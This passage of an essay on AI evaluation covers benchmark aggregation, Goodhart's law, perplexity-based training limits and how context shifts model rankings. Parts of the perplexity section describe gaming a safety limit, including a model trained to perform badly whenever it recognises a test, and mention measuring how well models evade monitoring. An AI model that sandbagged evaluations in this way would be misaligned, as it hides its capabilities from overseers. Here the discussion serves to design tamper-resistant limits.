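The same effect occurs in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models in the HELM results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Such changes of order occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

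Majority voting avoids this problem, since A's contest with B no longer depends on C, but it can produce a cycle in which every model loses to another and none wins overall. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle like this in 51 subjects, although they searched for combinations of metrics that produced one.

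### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models, so it need not apply to a rule that averages their scores. Suppose A scores 80 and B scores 70 on each of three tasks, and A scores 40 and B scores 90 on each of two others. A's average is 64 and B's is 78, and adding a third model changes neither average. B's lead is also reasonable, because B loses three tasks by 10 points each and wins two by 50 points each.

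Averaging is difficult because it requires deciding how much a point on one scale is worth on another, as the earlier choice between chatbots C and D showed. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average, and that a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another. To test how much this matters, they imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together, which reduces the task's influence on the average, but it shouldn't change the models' order on that task. In the example, if more than 70% of the answers on the last two tasks became random, B's 50-point lead on each would shrink to less than 15 points, and A would lead overall.

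Zhang and Hardt used this test on seven benchmarks that average scores. For eleven that use win rates, they checked whether adding weaker models could reorder the top 20% of models. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much model rankings differ across its tasks. More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could change places was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates.

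On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, 54% of model pairs could change places. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are more similar, only 12% could. These are worst cases, because an algorithm looked for the most disruptive changes and could make nearly all of a task's answers random. When at least half the answers on every task had to stay intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change places.

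The result implies a tradeoff between the range of abilities a benchmark measures and the stability of its ranking. When tasks rank models differently, the winner depends more on the weights or on which other models are included. The weights hardly matter if the tasks all produce similar rankings, but then a single task would have given much the same result. One overall ranking is therefore safest where a common factor, like the one Epoch AI found, explains most of the variation in scores.

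Relaxing Arrow's first condition is another way to avoid his impossibility result. The condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics tend to follow patterns. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be ordered along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking.

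Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% when the rankings were random. It always did so with three accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which overlap less in what they measure.

They also suggest what to do in the remaining cases. An evaluator can check whether one model beats every other, even if the rest of the ranking is inconsistent. If none does, the evaluator can find the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, then choose from that shortlist based on the application's needs. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, this produced a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the other 19.

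A consistent ranking can still be a poor basis for a decision, because majority voting counts every metric equally. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, but another came first overall because it did better on speed and length. If the benchmark had included two more accuracy metrics that ranked the models the same way, the more accurate version would have won by three votes to two. Choosing metrics therefore has the same effect as choosing weights, but is harder to notice.

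Ranking rules also differ in how easily a developer can rig them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training for it to take first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks, the number was typically 22 for mean win rate and 13 for a simple average. Mean win rate is harder to rig this way, but adding a weak model can upset its rankings, so a benchmark's makers have to decide which problem worries them more.

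### Keeping measures that conflict

Dai and Xiao think developers and regulators should stop treating contradictions between measures as a fault. They give three reasons for keeping measures that can't all be fully satisfied at once.

Dai and Xiao argue on moral grounds that each measure represents somebody's view of what matters. If Broward County had dropped false positive rates because they conflict with equal precision, its reports would no longer have shown the conflict, but defendants would still have had a reason to complain. They also argue that concepts such as fairness have no single essence. They compare fairness to games, Wittgenstein's example, which resemble each other in various ways without all sharing one feature. Any formula captures only part of such a concept, so dropping one loses information.

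The third argument is practical. Dai and Xiao say that training a model on conflicting goals can make it more reliable, because it can't use a shortcut that serves only one of them. In one medical-imaging study they cite, a privacy safeguard limited how much a model could memorise about individual patients. The model's performance fell by 2% on data from its own hospital but rose by 5% at another hospital. This is useful evidence that a second goal can help a model cope with new data, but weaker evidence that the conflict between goals helps, since a second goal that didn't conflict might have helped as much.

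Dai and Xiao accept a version of this objection. They agree that measures represent different people's values by being diverse, and that consistent measures would be better if they could represent those values equally well. But they reply that people's values conflict, so measures that represent them well will almost certainly conflict too. This reply is convincing for COMPAS, where judges and defendants had good reasons to look at different figures. It doesn't justify keeping every measure, because some, such as the cost predictions used as a proxy for patients' health, are poor measures of anything that matters.

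Keeping conflicting measures also creates problems. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, outside the exceptional cases, critics can find reasonable grounds to call any set of risk scores biased. A vendor, in turn, can often find a fairness measure on which its product does well. Given a long list of measures with no limits attached, ProPublica and Northpointe could have gone on citing different ones.

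Dai and Xiao therefore want evaluators to set a tolerance for each measure and publish a sheet explaining what the measure captures, what it leaves out and whose values it reflects. The tolerances would depend on the risks, the law and the priorities of the people concerned. For instance, before buying a tool, a county could decide that neither precision nor false positive rates may differ between groups by more than five points. COMPAS would have met the limit for precision but not for false positives. The county could then have looked for another tool, relaxed the limit and explained why, or decided not to use a risk score.

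## Whether a single number survives being made a target or a limit

If a county announces a five-point limit on differences in error rates, every vendor has a reason to meet it. Some will build a fairer tool, but others may find a way to change the number while their tool treats defendants much as before. Goodhart's law warns that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tended to break down when central banks used them to steer the economy.

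This is too strong as a universal law, since a hospital that sets out to raise recall may simply find more melanomas. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that can spoil a measure, three of which help explain what has happened to AI benchmarks.

### Luck, extremes and gaming

The first mechanism needs no bad behaviour. A test score is partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick good luck along with good quality:

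score = quality + luck

If quality and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, a system that scores d points above average is, on average, better by

d × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of luck)

When luck causes a quarter of the variance in scores, a system that scores 20 points above average is only about 15 points better than average. The gap grows with the number of candidates, because each one is another chance for a lucky result.

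A measure can also track its goal in ordinary cases but not at the extremes. For example, among ordinary wildlife summaries, the more faithful ones are probably more useful, but a model can reach 100% faithfulness with summaries that contain very little information. More testing would not fix this problem, because the faithfulness score is accurate.

The third mechanism is gaming, in which someone deliberately changes the number without changing what it is supposed to measure. Whether they try to raise or lower it depends on how others use it. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to make a model look better than it is, while a developer who must stay under a safety limit has a reason to make it look less capable. The second is often easier, because giving wrong answers on purpose takes less skill than giving right ones.

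### Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ranking became one of the most watched in AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants of a model there in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, and new votes after release gradually remove the part due to luck.

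Collecting fresh votes for a leaderboard doesn't help if the model being ranked is not the one released. Meta's "experimental" chat version of Maverick took second place, but TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies had far more Arena data to train on than others. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received about 30% between them. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on the MMLU exam questions did not improve. The model had got better at giving answers that Arena's voters prefer, which matters much more to a chatbot company than to a hospital.

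SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, lost its value without anyone needing to cheat. OpenAI, which had helped create the test, said so in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives OpenAI's two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had checked the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks.

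Those faults hardly mattered when the best models solved a third of the tasks. But a model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%, and the leading models had already passed 80%. Near that level, a model gains mainly by guessing details that the task never mentioned or by remembering the original fix. At the highest scores, gains therefore stopped reliably reflecting the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, as the second mechanism predicts.

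Defenders of single numbers can reply that a benchmark doesn't have to last forever. This one guided work on coding agents for about 18 months, and developers have since moved to harder tests. The reply is weaker for a safety limit, which has to keep working while companies with a lot of money at stake put pressure on it.

### Pachocki's case for perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for such a limit. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

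loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, compared with about 50% at a loss of 0.70. Better prediction also means better compression, because a program can use short codes for expected tokens and longer codes for unexpected ones. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

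Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training one big compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. If so, better compression is an early sign of new abilities, including ones that nobody has written a test for yet. The measure of compression also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research, which matters if AI takes over more of it.

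To support the case, OpenAI published its models' losses on its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It started falling again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

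The proposal appears in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post by David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law. Developers would agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

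Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not perplexity alone. According to *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also concedes that loss depends on the choice of text and on how a model divides it into tokens, that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that it may be too remote from what models do in practice.

### An acceleration on one measure

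METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of leading models, reanalysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Lowering the loss by 0.1 would take OpenAI about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

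The figure of seven is not very firm. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier trend line in particular has to cover both a sharp improvement after GPT-3.5 and a long period with almost no improvement.

It is also unclear what accelerated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no matching change in 2026, and neither does METR's index. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. Progress in that ability could have kept benchmark scores rising while the loss was not improving, so the trend in scores would not visibly change when the loss later improved. They call this a possible explanation, in a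 research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that clears a backlog will show a steep improvement for a while. On this account the new slope is a poor guide to the next few years.

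The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change is an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, is some evidence that the change is real, since it also seems to fall faster in 2026. But Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear there, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

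Something like the reverse happened when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Capability scores began rising faster while OpenAI's loss barely moved. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because recent training had not concentrated on that kind of work. A regulator who asked whether AI progress was speeding up would therefore have gotten different answers in 2024 and in 2026, depending on which number they had chosen.

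### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also thinks loss measures capability far better than the total computing power used in training does. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

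One is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems or writing code and learns from feedback on the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
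| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with a smaller rise in scores from 130 to 133 to 140.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders can't fully check the scores or compare them directly with the public index. But an error would have to be very large to erase a gap of 22 points.

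Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how it arranges its training or the format of the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is at everything else, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Capability indexes can be gamed too, but Kaplan argues that this is harder to do.

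Manheim thinks that loss is harder to game than most plausible metrics, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. A lab can lower its loss only by predicting text better or training on the test data, whereas it can raise its loss just by predicting some text worse. Perplexity is therefore fairly robust as a target but fragile as a limit. Its good record as a research tool comes from years in which nobody gained by looking bad, so that record is little evidence of how well it would work as a limit.

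The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Mowshowitz shares the worry about RL but thinks Kaplan gives too much weight to the company's own alignment scores, which Kaplan calls only suggestive.

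According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could move very quickly once the limit was lifted or the milestone reached, and measuring existing models would not show how quickly.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit needs a common scale, and loss per token doesn't provide one. Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, and Manheim notes that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The effect is easy to see from

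loss per token = total loss on the text / number of tokens

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first company's tokeniser splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.90. If the second company's splits it into 1,700, its model's loss per token is 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window for transformative new abilities. The second company would have to stop, even though its model is no better than the first's.

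Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters, fixes this. If the passage has 5,000 characters, both models get 0.234. Several OpenAI researchers correctly replied to Manheim that the adjustment is not hard. But Manheim's complaint was that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should itself explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

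A change of tokeniser can also distort a single company's curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser split the same code into fewer tokens, it would have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress.

The choice of text is harder to fix. oaoage reports that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. A shared dataset would solve this only if no company could train on it, so an independent party would have to keep it secret and run the tests.

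### How much a perplexity limit would slow things down

Kaplan's pairs of models show that capability can rise at a fixed loss, but not how fast it usually does. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The method was to fit the equation

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the loss is that of the model before its later training, adjusted for differences between tokenisers. The coefficient c is then the yearly gain for models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

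6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A gain of 20 points would take nearly three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov points out that this may still be worth having, and might even be the right amount.

The 52% compares these models with the best open-weight models. Epoch's trend for the overall frontier is steeper, at 16.6 points a year, which would make the share about 42%. A bigger uncertainty is how developers would respond to a limit. The 19 models come from a period with no limit, when developers could improve pretraining as well as everything after it. Under a limit, they would put all their effort into whatever they could still improve, so capability at a fixed loss could rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

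In Ivanov's data, losses on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the estimate. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is an artefact of testing on code, as Ord worries it might be, though it can't rule that out for OpenAI's own models.

### Whether several measures are harder to game

By December the two companies agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Both published their losses, considered loss informative but incomplete, and wanted limits that also used other measurements. Kaplan would add measurements of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies still disagree about how much the limits should depend on loss. Pachocki wants the first limit to use "some key metric we can track across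 labs", whereas Kaplan's examples suggest that a lab could get around any limit based mainly on loss.

Adding measures makes gaming harder only if the rule for combining them is strict. Suppose a company can hide a model's strength cheaply on loss but only at great expense on a capability index. If the company must stop when the model crosses either limit, it has to hide the model's strength on both measures, including the expensive one. If it must stop only when the model crosses both, hiding the model's strength on loss is enough. An average is also vulnerable, since a bad enough loss can offset a high capability score. But the strict rule stops more models that pose no special danger. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 140, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 for its loss, even though GPT-4.5 scored below the capability limit.

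Engineers could test Kaplan's claim about cost directly by taking a model of known ability and trying to get it under a loss limit, then under a capability limit, then under both, with the same budget each time. They would measure how much each attempt cost and how much ability the model lost. If one trick worked on both measures, such as training the model to perform badly whenever it recognised a test, the second measure would have added little.

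Records from before and after a limit would help too, if companies reported both loss on a shared secret dataset and the finished model's capability. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year could serve as a baseline. If capability at a given loss suddenly jumped when a limit took effect, companies would be either gaming the measure or putting more into RL. To tell which, an inspector could train the pretrained model a little more on ordinary text and measure its loss again. Its loss would fall almost at once if it had merely learned to avoid the letter Z, but not if it was really worse at prediction. The inspector would need access to the pretrained model, and so far OpenAI and Anthropic have shared only curves they measured themselves.

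## Whether context changes the verdict on a system

Even a score that nobody has gamed can lead a buyer to the wrong system if performance varies with the user, the judge or the workplace. Strictly, context changes a verdict only when it changes what someone should do, either because the lower-ranked system is actually better or because a system that met its acceptance threshold in testing falls short in use. A defender of benchmarks can agree that context always adds detail but doubt that it often changes the verdict.

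### Telling models and judges about the user

Many benchmark questions have no single best answer. The best reply to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a healthy adult than for someone with high blood pressure. Researchers at Ai2 sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4o classify them. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, and a query could have more than one label.

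An open-ended question can still be a good test, so the researchers also asked three models which queries needed more context. All three agreed on 1,881, just over half. The models then wrote context for these as follow-up questions and answers, about nine per query. For the coffee query, one follow-up question is whether the user has hypertension. People who checked a sample judged 76% of the follow-up questions important.

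The experiment compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context; in the second, only the judges saw it; and in the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 queries for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The table shows the percentage of queries each model won; the rest were ties.

| Models compared | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
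|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The leader changed in two of the three pairs between the first column and the last, but the samples are small. The win rates exclude queries on which the judges reached no majority, so Gemini's lead over GPT-4o without context comes from 40 wins to 33. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, and one as large as GPT-4o's later lead, 48 wins to 30, about one time in twenty. It is safer to say that GPT-4o went from roughly level with Gemini to probably ahead. The shift is more convincing than either lead because AI judges, which rated the full set of queries, moved the same way. Their figures for GPT-4o and Gemini went from 39–53 to 68–32.

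When only the human judges had context (the middle column), their verdict on GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed. It changed once the models had the context too, but they were then doing a different task, tailoring an answer to one person instead of writing for anybody. The last column is therefore more relevant to a company whose chatbot knows its customers' circumstances, while the first two are more relevant if the chatbot gets questions from strangers without that background.

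With AI judges, however, adding the context turned GPT-4o's deficit into a lead of 54 to 46, even though the answers were the same. Ai2 attributes this to AI judges checking each answer against the listed conditions, which magnifies small differences. An evaluator who used only AI judges would have reported a reversal that human judges did not find.

Context also raised agreement among the human judges by 3 to 9 percentage points between the first setting and the last, but the gain was statistically significant only for Claude and Llama. Judges cited style and other surface features 5 to 7 points less often.

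The design shows the effect of context well because the queries stay the same while the context changes, but it can't show how often a buyer would see two models' ranking reverse. Ai2 chose pairs of models that were next to each other on Chatbot Arena, and models ranked that closely swap places easily. AI models generated the contexts, not people with their own questions, and newer models have replaced all six that Ai2 compared.

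### Changing the judge

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as successful if it passes automated tests, but a company needs fixes that the maintainers responsible for its code will accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest approval rate to expect and scaled up the AI results accordingly. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests.

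A drop of that size can change whether an agent meets a threshold. If a team wants at least half of an agent's fixes to be usable, an agent that scores 60% on the tests qualifies, but at 36% it doesn't. The drop doesn't necessarily change how models rank, and METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare them. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. Some of the maintainers' complaints were about style, which better instructions might have fixed.

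Replacing human judges with AI ones can go wrong in health care too. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) consulted five civil society organisations on how to test health chatbots. Human and AI ratings of accuracy were only weakly correlated, and for helpfulness the correlation between people and one AI judge was almost zero (0.02). Disagreement about individual answers doesn't always change the overall ranking, since errors can cancel out over many answers. But nobody could use those AI ratings to tell which answers people found helpful.

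Human judges also differ from each other. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chatted with two unnamed models at once on a topic of their choice, then picked the better one. The researchers covered 28 models and weighted the results to match the census. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best.

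Age changed the rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. On these results, the best model for an American student app would differ from the best model for a public library's help desk.

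The shifts in rank call for some caution. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a model can move several places on a tiny difference in votes. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants for studies like this one. The study also measures what people liked, and they may well prefer a friendly wrong answer to a curt correct one, even about health, the most common topic. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie 65% of the time, so ordinary conversations are a poor way to test those qualities.

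### Testing the person and the model together

In most of these studies, people judged a model's output. Researchers can also measure how well people do a task with a model's help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to test GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B alone, people alone, and people with one of the models. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

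GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 percentage points. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people could consult the model straight away, and to 5 points when they had tried the question themselves first. People often left out information when they asked for help, which hurt GPT-4o's performance. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. GPT-4o stayed ahead, but a 5-point lead might not justify its price to a school that would pay extra for a 25-point lead.

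Part of the mismatch between benchmark scores and users' results came from the exam format. When a model could answer only with a letter, its score differed from its users' results by 21 points on average. Letting it answer in its own words, which a developer can do without recruiting users, cut the difference to 10 points. The remaining gap still matters because the model's accuracy on a question correlated only loosely (about 0.45) with its users' accuracy on the same question.

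Two models so far apart were unlikely to swap ranks, and paid workers answering exam questions may not behave like people with problems of their own. A randomised medical trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* comes closer to a real choice between products. Participants judged whether cases needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only care at home, first without help and then with a tool. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, a symptom-checking app, and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT.

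The people in the trial gained nothing from using a language model, which would not have been easy to predict from tests of the tools alone. A review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found average accuracies of 58–70% for language models and 47–62% for laypeople, while symptom apps ranged from 26% to 88%. Based on these figures, language models looked like the safer choice.

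Most of Ada's advantage came from cases that needed no doctor. Ada's users correctly identified 13% of these before using it and 37% afterwards, while ChatGPT's users went from 16% to 8%. Both groups recognised more emergencies after using the tools, reaching 91% with ChatGPT and 82% with Ada, but neither improvement was statistically significant. A health service with overcrowded waiting rooms therefore has a good reason to prefer Ada, but one that cares mainly about missed emergencies can't choose between them on this evidence.

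The trial also helps explain why a tool's own accuracy is such a poor guide. When participants were wrong and Ada was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 63 of 170 cases, or 37%. Suppose people start with 53% accuracy and a perfect tool advises them. If they follow correct advice that rarely, and never abandon an answer that the tool confirms, they end up at

53% + 37% × 47% ≈ 70%

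so almost a third of their decisions would still be wrong. Improving the way a tool explains its advice could help more than making the advice more accurate.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the randomised trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points had a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a hospital that bought it on the basis of that score would have overestimated how well its doctors would do with it.

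The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but tested neither explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with the doctor. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with the new workflows than with conventional resources, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. How a hospital organises the work can therefore change whether a model is worth having, even when the model stays much the same.

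Randomised trials give the best evidence about cause, since chance decides who gets the tool. But most compare having a tool with having none. A hospital can use such trials to decide whether to adopt GPT-4, but not to learn whether the leading model on a benchmark is also the best of several for its doctors.

### Counting code and counting finished software

Software companies keep detailed records, so researchers can follow the effect of AI from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work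 alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a rise of 180%, while one who counted releases would report 30%. This contrast is slightly unfair to the newest tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, still far above the 30% rise in releases.

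Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function shows what this implies. If code and human effort have equal weight, and both start at 1, then

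output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 follows from the elasticity. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but any similar function has a ceiling.

Sales teams might look at a later outcome, such as how much people use a product. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

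*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times, so the firm could fairly say it had met its target.

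The number was also more reliable as a target than Goodhart's law might suggest. Developers could have raised it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes they later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues are less sure how much of the increase AI caused. They estimate a rise of about 1.5 times by comparing each developer before and after adoption and allowing for company-wide trends, but the true effect could be anywhere between that and 2.09.

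But each code reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. An executive could decide to expand the programme because of the pull requests, while a security officer could want to stop it because of the drop in human review. The stable rate of reversals offers the security officer some reassurance, but it wouldn't reflect faults that take longer to appear.

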